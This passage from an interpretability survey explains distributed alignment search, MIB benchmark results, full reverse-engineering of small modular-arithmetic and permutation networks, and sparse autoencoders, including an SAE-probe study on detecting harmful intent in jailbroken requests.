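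DAS doesn't determine where in the network to look, and *PLOT* (2026) proposes a way to narrow the candidates. DAS also requires a full algorithm and the right answer for every swap. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) replaces the algorithm with a list of possible answers and a rule for how they should change, and takes the expected answers from the model itself. For a multiple-choice question, the list is the four answer labels, and the rule is that the position chosen in the source should replace the one chosen in the base. With the same amount of data and training, this method did about as well as DAS on MIB.

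#### Dormant pathways

Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that a subspace swap can succeed by activating a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for one answer and −1 for the other, but no later layer reads it. The second affects the output, but is 0 on every prompt. Swapping along the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ from a source of (1, 0) into a base of (−1, 0) gives

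$$(0.5,\ 0.5) + (-0.5,\ 0.5) = (0,\ 1)$$

The second number is now 1 and the output changes, although neither prompt used that pathway. Makelov and colleagues reported such cases in IOI and factual recall. They also suggested that this effect helps explain why edits can work in layers that causal tracing doesn't pick out.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that even intuitive, desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition, so the proposed test would reject good explanations along with bad ones. They attributed the cases found in real models to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the subspaces. The two-number example shows that the problem is possible, but the exchange doesn't settle how common it is. A useful check is to patch the whole activation as well. In the two-number example, doing so gives (1, 0) and leaves the output unchanged, which is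 a reason to be suspicious of the partial swap's success.

#### Alignment maps that are too flexible

DAS uses a linear map of the activations, but causal abstraction also allows nonlinear ones. A researcher could transform the activations with a neural network, swap part of the result and transform back. In 2025 Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that, under what they consider reasonable assumptions, a flexible enough map of this kind can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on IOI using language models with random weights. The map had effectively learned the task, as an overly flexible probe can.

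Muratore and Mathis use only linear maps for this reason. But a linear map, like a linear probe, can miss a variable that the network represents non-linearly. Someone who uses a non-linear map should at least repeat the analysis on a network with random weights.

### The MIB benchmark

MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compares these methods on common tasks, with separate tracks for finding circuits and for locating variables. Both tracks use IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions whose answers are in the prompt, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. The variable track also uses RAVEL, a set of questions about the country, continent and language of cities. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B and a specially trained model that contains a known IOI circuit. Researchers submit their results for scoring on private test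 questions.

#### Locating circuits

For each circuit size $k$, as a proportion of all connections, the benchmark keeps the circuit and patches everything else with activations from a counterfactual prompt, MIB's term for the corrupted prompt. Faithfulness is

$$f(k) = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing kept})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{nothing kept})}$$

so a circuit that behaves exactly like the model scores 1. Two summaries combine ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the connections:

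$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk$$

CPR measures how well circuits do the task, and higher is better. CMD measures how far the circuits' behaviour is from the full model's, and 0 is best. If a method's circuits score 1.5 at almost every size, its CPR is about 1.5, which looks excellent, but its CMD is about 0.5, which is poor.

The table gives CMD scores from Mueller and colleagues. The methods used counterfactual prompts to choose the circuits, except in the column for average values. EAP-IG-inputs averages gradients at points between the embeddings of the original and counterfactual prompts, and EAP-IG-activations does the same between their activations. The method in the last column scores whole components instead of connections.

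| Task and model | Random | EAP, average values | EAP | EAP-IG-inputs | EAP-IG-activations | Whole components, IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| IOI, Gemma-2 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| IOI, Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
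| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | 0.73 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma-2 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| ARC (easy), Gemma-2 | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| ARC (easy), Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| ARC (challenge), Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.67 |

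EAP-IG-inputs was the best method across CMD and CPR combined. Using average activations instead of activations from counterfactual prompts worsened EAP's CMD on IOI in GPT-2 from 0.03 to 0.29. This comparison favours counterfactual prompts because the scoring also uses them.

Exact patching of every connection did surprisingly badly. It scored 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5. On the model with a known circuit, its AUROC was 0.28, well below chance, while EAP-IG-activations reached 0.81. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because the method is slow, and that the effects of changing single connections may not predict the effect of changing many together.

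#### Locating variables

In the variable track, researchers say which part of an activation represents a given variable, and their answer is scored by interchange intervention accuracy. Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with methods that convert the activation into features and then learn which features to swap. The features came from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variation, or from publicly available sparse autoencoders. They also tried selecting from the activation's original dimensions, which they call neurons even in the residual stream, and swapping the whole activation. The table shows percentages for Llama-3.1, averaged over layers.

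| Variable | DAS | Plain dimensions | PCA | Autoencoder features | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice: position of answer | 77 | 66 | 53 | 58 | 46 |
| Multiple choice: answer letter | 94 | 86 | 65 | 80 | 77 |
| ARC (easy): position of answer | 74 | 69 | 72 | 55 | 47 |
| ARC (easy): answer letter | 88 | 85 | 84 | 74 | 68 |
| Addition: carry | 54 | 47 | 37 | 38 | 35 |
| City: country | 58 | 53 | 48 | 50 | 47 |
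| City: continent | 75 | 68 | 62 | 64 | 53 |
| City: language | 63 | 58 | 53 | 55 | 47 |

DAS came first in every row and had the lowest prediction error on IOI in GPT-2. This is partly because DAS builds its directions from examples of the variable, while the other methods only use those examples to choose among existing features. Every method did poorly on the carry, and in Gemma-2 the scores were at chance. The models may not compute a carry at all, or may represent it non-linearly.

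The comparison between autoencoder features and plain dimensions is fairer, because both used the same selection procedure. Autoencoder features did worse in all eight rows for Llama-3.1 and at best about as well elsewhere. This is evidence against using these autoencoders to locate a variable the researcher has already specified, but the comparison doesn't test whether they help discover variables nobody had thought of.

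### Later results on MIB

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition based on MIB. In the circuit track, averaging the scores of several methods gave a CPR of 2.43 on IOI in GPT-2, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG-inputs. In the variable track, one team added a simple non-linear step to DAS and raised its accuracy for a city's country in Llama-3.1 from 58% to 70%. A more flexible version did no better. Arad and colleagues cite Sutter's result and call for further checks that such methods find variables already in the model instead of learning them.

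Autoencoders did poorly on this test in MIB, but other methods that work without labels can do better. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides activation space into regions, each with its own small set of directions. On the city questions, this method beat PCA and sparse autoencoders by 3 to 16 points, and beat plain dimensions in five of six cases.

RelP averaged a CMD of 0.08 on Llama-3.1, the same as EAP and slightly better than EAP-IG-inputs at 0.10. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) also reports scores comparable to those of EAP and EAP-IG. The largest improvement came in September 2026 from Matryoshka Attribution, by Arora, Acharya and colleagues. The method gives every component a score, then repeatedly picks a random circuit size, keeps that many top-scoring components, patches the rest and adjusts the scores to preserve the original answer. It ranked first on the leaderboard with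 an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

A CPR of 5.6 means that the circuits give the right answer a much larger advantage than the model does. Arora, Acharya and colleagues acknowledge this flaw in the measure and note that large circuits dominate it. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues scored the released circuits on all twelve combinations of task and model, their CMD averaged about 0.92, compared with 0.24 for JuntaLearner. Matryoshka's circuits did recover the behaviour at smaller sizes. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, reports several such measures separately because they need not agree. CPR is more relevant for finding components that promote a behaviour, while CMD is more relevant for explaining what the model normally does.

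## Complete explanations of small networks

Researchers can score a circuit found in a language model, but they usually have no correct answer to check it against. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by studying a system that engineers already understand at every level. They applied standard neuroscience analyses to the 3,510 transistors of a simulated MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I, while it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

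Removing transistors one at a time, a form of ablation, made no difference in 1,565 cases and stopped all three games in 1,560. Removing some of the others stopped only one game. A researcher could wrongly conclude from this that a transistor is specific to Donkey Kong, when each transistor is part of a general function such as adding two bits. The activity of five other transistors closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel, although none had a direct role in setting it. A statistical test for influence between regions correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, but for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. Compressing all the activity into six components recovered the clock signal, which is real but reveals little about how the chip computes.

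These analyses were harder because starting a game uses many of the chip's functions at once. Jonas and Kording suggest that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation. A small network trained on one exact task does repeat a single operation.

### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113 (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). The network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by 113, so 100 and 20 give 7. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, memorised them, and only much later began to get the other pairs right.

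The finished network arranges the numbers around circles, like the hours on a clock. For a frequency $k$, it gives the number $a$ the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and its embedding contains $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$. As $a$ runs from 0 to 112, these values trace waves with $k$ cycles. The attention and MLP layers then add the two angles, $\theta = w_k a$ and $\varphi = w_k b$, using trigonometric identities:

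$$\cos(\theta+\varphi) = \cos\theta\cos\varphi - \sin\theta\sin\varphi$$

$$\sin(\theta+\varphi) = \cos\theta\sin\varphi + \sin\theta\cos\varphi$$

A full turn returns to the starting point, so the remainder needs no separate step. The last matrices give each possible answer $c$ a score of roughly

$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the weight on each frequency. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer. One frequency would be enough in principle, but the margin would be tiny. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 still gets 0.998. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer gets −0.99. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which together clearly favour the right answer.

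This formula accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Ablations provide stronger evidence. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss significantly, while removing everything except those five lowered it by 70%. Nanda and colleagues also replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines, which raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged. When they instead blocked the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines from the neurons to the output, the network did worse than it would have by giving every answer the same probability.

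So the network needs the five frequencies and very little else. The account did not fully explain how ReLU neurons, which can't multiply directly, produce the products in the identities. In 2024 Chun Hei Yip and colleagues explained part of this by showing that the neurons together approximate an integral.

### Other algorithms for the same task

A network can give the right answers without using this algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59. They called the algorithm described above the "clock" and found a different one, the "pizza", in a network whose attention weights were all fixed at the same value.

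The pizza algorithm also puts numbers on a circle, but it uses the midpoint between the two inputs instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 6 and 10 all add up to 4, and all three midpoints lie on the line from 2 to 8. The network can therefore find the sum from the line the midpoint is on. This fails for numbers directly opposite each other, because their midpoint is always the centre. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, but a different sum.

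Each circle's contribution to the score of $c$ shows the weakness:

$$\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The first factor is close to zero for inputs on nearly opposite sides of a circle. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles, this formula explained about 99% of the variance in the network's scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. Accuracy was 32.8% with one circle, 91.4% with three and 100% with the complete network. Using more circles helps because numbers that are opposite on one circle may be close together on another.

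Increasing the attention switched networks from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm, and wider networks needed more attention before they switched. Many networks used neither algorithm in a clean form. The embeddings formed circles in only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task, and in 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The cutoff for counting as a circle was strict, so some of the rest may have been nearly circular, but others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single, more abstract algorithm to reconcile such findings.

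An algorithm can also look messy because researchers describe it in the wrong terms. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that networks trained to multiply modulo a prime used all frequencies about equally, but didn't attempt a full explanation. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributed the even use of frequencies to the choice of waves, which suited addition but not multiplication.

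Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. For example, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$ (27 leaves a remainder of 6). To multiply 2 by 6, one can add the exponents to get $3^5$, which leaves a remainder of 5, as 12 does. The network turned out to multiply this way, and when the numbers were ordered by exponent, its embeddings again used only a few frequencies. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) also found the trigonometric mechanism in an image generator that learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

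### Two explanations of one kind of network

The best-documented disagreement is about networks that multiply permutations. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and they form a group called $S_5$. The product $ab$ of two permutations means applying $b$ and then $a$, and the order matters. Three teams studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons that had learned to predict $ab$ from $a$ and $b$.

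Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained these networks using representations. A representation gives every permutation $a$ a matrix $\rho(a)$ such that $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$. They proposed that the network looks up the two matrices, multiplies them and gives each answer $c$ the score

$$\text{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big)$$

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and here it is largest when $c = ab$. The clock algorithm is a special case in which the matrices are rotations.

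In the main network that Chughtai and colleagues studied, two representations, one using single numbers and one using 4 × 4 matrices, accounted for nearly all of the embeddings and 84.8% of the variance in the scores. Removing the part of the neurons' activations that matched the 4 × 4 product raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55. Networks that started from different random weights learned different sets of representations, so they concluded that the general algorithm was universal but its details varied.

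In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same setup and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that the signal a neuron received from each input took only a few distinct values. A typical neuron detects something like whether the product moves object 1 to place 5. This happens when $b$ moves object 1 to some place $m$, and $a$ moves whatever is in place $m$ to place 5. Each place has its own number, which is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4. The neuron receives from $a$ the number of the place that $a$ moves to place 5, and from $b$ the negative of the number of the place where $b$ moves object 1, so the two signals cancel exactly when the places match.

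An active neuron is therefore evidence that the product doesn't move object 1 to place 5. Combining such tests for all 25 object-place pairs identifies the product. The permutations that pass one of these tests form a coset, which is a shifted copy of a smaller group inside $S_5$.

Stander and colleagues tested this on 128 networks. Reversing the sign of the signals from both inputs left accuracy at 100%, as their account predicts, and reversing only one reduced it to 0%. ReLU discards negative sums, so each neuron misses some of the permutations it should rule out. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value reduced the loss, as expected. They found no evidence that the networks multiplied matrices larger than 1 × 1, and showed that most of the evidence for representations would also appear if the networks used cosets.

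Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that both teams had described single neurons correctly but hadn't fully explained how the neurons work together. The 4 × 4 matrices act on a set of five evenly spaced vectors merely by swapping them around. Each neuron corresponds to an ordered pair of these vectors, $v$ and $v'$. Its signals from the two inputs, and its effect on the score of $c$, are proportional to

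$$v^\top\rho(a)\,u, \qquad -u^\top\rho(b)\,v', \qquad -v^\top\rho(c)\,v'$$

where the vector $u$ is the same for all 25 pairs. The matrices explain why the first team saw representations. Cosets appear because many permutations move a given vector to the same place.

The new account also explained the first team's finding that networks learned one representation with 4 × 4 matrices much more often than another of the same size. The rarer one needs at least ten vectors, and so 100 neurons, compared with 25 for the more common one.

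Wu and colleagues also repeated the coset interventions on a network they knew couldn't fit the coset account, and the results went in the same direction as before. The tests could therefore provide strong evidence against the account but only weak evidence for it.

### Proofs as a measure of an explanation

To compare the accounts more strictly, Wu and colleagues turned each into a proof about the network's accuracy. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) had introduced this method. Researchers write a program that uses the network's weights and an explanation of the network to compute a guaranteed minimum accuracy. The guarantee must hold even if the explanation is false, so the program assumes the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out.

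Running the network on every input gives its exact accuracy but takes the longest, while a program that always returns 0% is fast but guarantees nothing. A good explanation should quickly guarantee a high accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that the method therefore rewards explanations that are both accurate and simple.

For the permutation networks, the program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. Suppose that, on some input, the idealised network scores the right answer at least 5 points above any other, and the real network's imperfections can change that margin by at most 3 points. The real network must then also be right on that input. Because of the symmetry in Wu and colleagues' account, one run of the idealised network establishes its margin for every input.

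They applied this to 100 networks trained on $S_5$. The proofs took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks. For roughly half, the guarantee was 0%. Many of these visibly differed from the account, for instance by lacking neurons for some pairs of vectors. The coset explanation gave a guarantee of 0% for every network.

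That 0% doesn't refute the coset explanation, because Wu and colleagues wrote the program for it themselves and concede that some of its worst-case assumptions may have been too harsh. A high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, but a low one may only mean that nobody has found a good proof.

Gross and colleagues had developed the method on 151 small attention-only transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. These networks attend about 3.4 times as much to a number as to the one just below it, then copy whatever they attend to. Trying all 16.8 million inputs takes about 140 trillion operations and shows an average accuracy of 99.92%. A proof that splits the network into its separate paths and uses the fact that the order of the numbers hardly matters needs about 34 million operations and guarantees at least 95.3%. A proof that also uses the rest of the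 explanation needs about 2 million and guarantees at least 70.2%. Among proofs of similar length, guarantees were higher for networks that fitted the explanation more closely.

The guarantee weakens because small errors could all add up. If ten parts of a network each shift a score by 1 point in a random direction, the total shift is typically about 3 points, but a proof has to allow for 10 unless the explanation rules that out. In the real networks, applying this kind of worst-case reasoning to one matrix product gave an error bound orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel.

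### Networks with a known algorithm

Researchers can avoid disputes about how a network works by writing its algorithm themselves, so that every step is known. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short human-readable program into the weights of a transformer. However, these weights are unlike those that training produces, and nobody could write a full language model this way.

*InterpBench* (2024) therefore trains networks to carry out known algorithms, most of them generated by *Tracr*. It contains 86 small transformers with known circuits. The circuit-finding method ACDC identified these circuits substantially better than subnetwork probing, which learns which parts of a network to keep. Its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of EAP-IG, the much faster gradient method, which supports using EAP-IG, at least on circuits of this kind.

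Each of these networks does only one thing, so a circuit-finding method doesn't have to separate the target circuit from thousands of others. *InterpBench* treats its results as a minimum standard, arguing that a method that fails on these networks won't be faithful in a large language model. As with other planted answers, a network trained to follow a chosen algorithm may also differ from one that learned its own.

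### How far the results carry over

The successes depended on conditions that language models don't meet. The tasks had exact mathematical descriptions, and researchers could test every possible input. Even so, the work took a lot of manual effort. Barez and colleagues judge that understanding of large models still lags behind the models' capabilities.

The failures are more likely than the successes to carry over to large models. Competent teams with full access to a tiny network reached incompatible conclusions, and each team's evidence looked convincing until someone ran a stricter test. Changing one attention setting produced a different algorithm. An explanation of one language model may therefore not hold for the next version, even if the two behave alike.

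*Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) aims to calculate what a network will learn before it is trained, instead of reconstructing the solution afterwards. The calculation uses only the group's multiplication table and the way the group permutes the inputs, and it covers permutation multiplication and three related tasks. A successful prediction would be stronger evidence than an explanation fitted after training, but the method needs a complete table of correct answers, which doesn't exist for ordinary language. For larger networks, Gross and colleagues suggest giving up worst-case guarantees and estimating how errors typically combine.

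## Sparse autoencoders

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second and much simpler network, to find the features that a language model represents. They cannot yet explain a language model as completely as they can explain a network that adds two numbers, but a list of its features would be a start. If the superposition hypothesis is right, these features are directions in the model's activation space, and they outnumber its neurons. Researchers collect activations from one place in the model, and the SAE learns, without labels, to rebuild each one as a sum of a few directions from a long list called a dictionary.

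### How the method works

An encoder turns the activation $x$ into a list of strengths $z$, and a decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation of $x$:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of $z$ is called a latent, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction. In one typical set-up for the model Gemma-2-2B, $x$ has 2,304 numbers and $z$ has 73,728, of which 80 to 320 are above zero for an average token. Training minimises

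$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_j z_j$$

so the SAE pays for errors in the reconstruction and also for every latent it uses.

Training trades off reconstruction error against the sparsity penalty. Suppose an activation is $a$ times the unit-length direction of a single latent. If the latent has value $z$, the loss is $(a-z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is lowest at $z = a - \lambda/2$, or at zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a feature of strength 1 is reconstructed at 0.8, and any feature weaker than 0.2 disappears. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer active latents for a person to read, but the reconstruction loses more of the weak features and shrinks the strong ones further.

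Newer designs avoid shrinking the active latents. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty. A JumpReLU SAE leaves latents above a learned threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero. It penalizes the number of active latents instead of their strength. Both designs still give up some reconstruction accuracy for sparsity.

Once the SAE is trained, researchers label its latents by looking at the text that activates them most, much as they do with neurons. To steer the model, they set one latent to a chosen value, decode the latents, and add back the part of the activation that the SAE did not reconstruct. In 2024 Anthropic used a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge to make a chatbot keep bringing up the bridge in its answers.

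### Splitting, absorption and the choice of dictionary

It is tempting to read the dictionary as the model's own list of concepts. Two small examples show why that is risky.

Suppose that Python code gives the activation (1, 0.2) and JavaScript gives (1, −0.2). An SAE with a single latent would do best with the direction (1, 0). This latent is active on both languages, so a researcher would label it "programming", and the squared error is 0.04 for each. An SAE with two latents can match one to each language. This reduces the error to zero with still only one active latent per token, but no latent now represents programming in general. This is called feature splitting, and neither dictionary is more correct.

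Now suppose the true features are programming, (1, 0), and Python, (0, 1). General talk about programming gives (1, 0) and Python code gives (1, 1). A dictionary that matches the true features needs two latents for Python code, with strengths that add up to 2. A dictionary containing (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) reconstructs both equally well and needs only one latent for Python code, at strength 1.41. Training therefore favours the wrong dictionary. Its "programming" latent doesn't activate on Python code, because the Python latent already includes the programming direction. The text that activates the "programming" latent most would still be about programming, so the label would look correct and the exception would be easy to miss.

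Reconstruction alone can't settle which dictionary is right. For any invertible matrix $M$,

$$W_{\text{dec}}\,z = (W_{\text{dec}}M)(M^{-1}z)$$

so one can mix the directions, unmix the strengths and get the same output. Sparsity rules out most of these mixtures, but which one it favours depends on the size of the dictionary and the form of the penalty. As Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, the general problem of finding a sparse dictionary is computationally hard and need not have a unique answer. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose showed that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting weights learn different features. If a concept has no latent, that is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

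### Latents as probes

An imperfect dictionary might still be useful. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on the practical problem of detecting harmful intent in users' requests, even when a jailbreak disguises it. They expected a probe built from a few latents to rely on the relevant concepts rather than accidental patterns in the training data, and so to work better on unfamiliar requests.

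The probes were trained on 4,046 prompts to Gemma 2 9B. Some harmful requests came with jailbreaks, and some harmless prompts contained harmful-looking text but asked only, for instance, how many words it had. The 3,850 prompts in the final test came from other datasets and used jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training data.

An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Single latents couldn't fit even the training data. About 20 latents together were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The gap existed partly because the SAEs lost relevant information. A linear probe trained on the reconstructed activations instead of the originals had an AUROC 0.002 lower on familiar prompts and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar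 ones.

The linear probe was so close to perfect that an SAE could at best have matched it. The SAEs also helped improve the linear probe by exposing a flaw in the data. An early version had questions only among the harmless prompts, which the team noticed because one of the best latents responded to question marks. They removed such clues before training the final probes. Still, Smith and colleagues concluded from this and other negative results that SAEs were unlikely to transform the field, and moved away from basic research on them. They couldn't tell whether the model doesn't represent harmful intent as a combination of a few concepts or whether their SAEs had failed to learn those concepts cleanly.

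Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a much broader test with 113 classification tasks, such as recognising basketball players' names or front-page headlines. Their SAE probes were logistic regressions on the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two classes. They tested whether adding SAE probes to a set of five standard methods improved results. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and recorded its test score, once with SAE probes among the options and once without.

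With plenty of balanced training data, SAE probes were chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding them to the available methods slightly lowered the average score. This is unsurprising, since sparse probes should help most when data is poor, but they also gave no meaningful gain with as few as two training examples or with very unequal classes. They did no better than logistic regression when up to half of the labels were wrong, and they often did worse when the test data was of a different kind from the training data. For example, one latent recognised the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 on French translations because the latent did not activate on the French phrase.

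Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues showed how such a result can arise. When all probes used only the last token, SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of tasks. Taking each latent's maximum over the whole text raised this to 19.6%, but it gave the SAE probes access to every token while the baselines still used only one. Anthropic had given its baseline the maximum of each raw dimension, which works poorly because single dimensions of the residual stream have no special meaning. Against a baseline that learned how much weight to give each token, SAE probes won on 8.7% of tasks.

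### Steering on AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and steering with 500 concepts on two Gemma-2 models. For detection, an SAE latent chosen by its automatic label had an AUROC of 0.695, compared with 0.942 for difference in means. Choosing the latent with labelled examples instead raised the SAE's score to 0.917. Most of the shortfall was therefore due to bad labels, and the dictionary often contained a latent that tracked the concept.

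For steering, the model answers ordinary instructions while a method pushes it towards a concept. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept, and the score is the harmonic mean

$$\frac{3}{1/F + 1/I + 1/C}$$

which is zero if any of the three ratings is zero. A method that forces the concept in but ruins the answer therefore earns nothing. SAEs scored 0.165, difference in means 0.239 and prompting 0.894.

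In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen replied in *Steering LLMs?* that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. They changed how latents are labeled, running Gemma-2-9B on posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums and looking for latents whose activity predicted users' tags for the posts, such as "baseball". After dropping rare tags and latents with little effect on the output, they kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs. They also tuned the steering strength separately for each latent, whereas *AxBench* had used one strength for all.

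On several forums, the latents then steered much better than SAEs had in the original benchmark, but still worse than prompting. Their scores were close to the benchmark's original result for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. The concepts had also become easier, since prompting improved with the new labels too. That doesn't seem to explain the whole improvement, because the gap between SAEs and prompting mostly closed on ratings for including the concept. But Jørgensen and Hansen steered only with the latents that best matched a tag, so they showed that some latents steer well, not that a user can expect to find one for a given concept. They describe steering with latents as controlled damage to the model, more useful for checking a label than for running a product.

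A latent with a good description isn't necessarily good for steering. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs on three models and compared how well descriptions predicted the latents' activity with how well the latents steered. The rank correlation was 0.298, so the more interpretable of two SAEs also steered better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They then chose latents by how much each one changed the model's confidence in its next token. This raised steering scores by 52.5% over the best earlier selection method, and among these latents, steering no longer correlated with interpretability.

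### Comparisons with known features and random dictionaries

Poor results on practical tasks don't show that a dictionary is wrong. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether SAEs find the correct features by making artificial activations from features they had chosen. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them. They gave the SAEs the right number of latents and the right sparsity target, which nobody knows for a real model. They counted a feature as recovered if the direction of at least one latent was close to it.

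When every feature was equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, so the task was solvable. JumpReLU, BatchTopK (which keeps the largest latents across a whole batch of tokens) and Matryoshka (which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones) recovered almost none. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200 features. Yet all three designs had an explained variance of about 0.67, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

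In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs reached an explained variance of about 0.71. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Rare features contribute little to the average error, so learning them reduces an SAE's loss only slightly. This matters for safety because the features an auditor most wants to find may be rare.

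The exact percentages may not carry over to language models. The artificial data was more crowded, with an average of one active feature for every 5 dimensions, compared with one active latent for every 7 to 29 dimensions in the SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B. But real features are correlated, which Korznikov and colleagues expect to make recovery harder.

The tests on real models, where nobody knows the true features, compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose training was restricted. One version had a decoder fixed at random directions, so training could change only which inputs activated each latent. Another had a fixed random encoder. In a "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions could change, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

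On Gemma-2-2B, the soft-frozen SAEs came close to the ordinary ones on most measures. Their explained variance was 0.79, compared with 0.85 for ordinary SAEs, and their score for automatic descriptions was 0.88, compared with 0.90. They did as well or better at editing facts, for example making the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it says Parisians speak.

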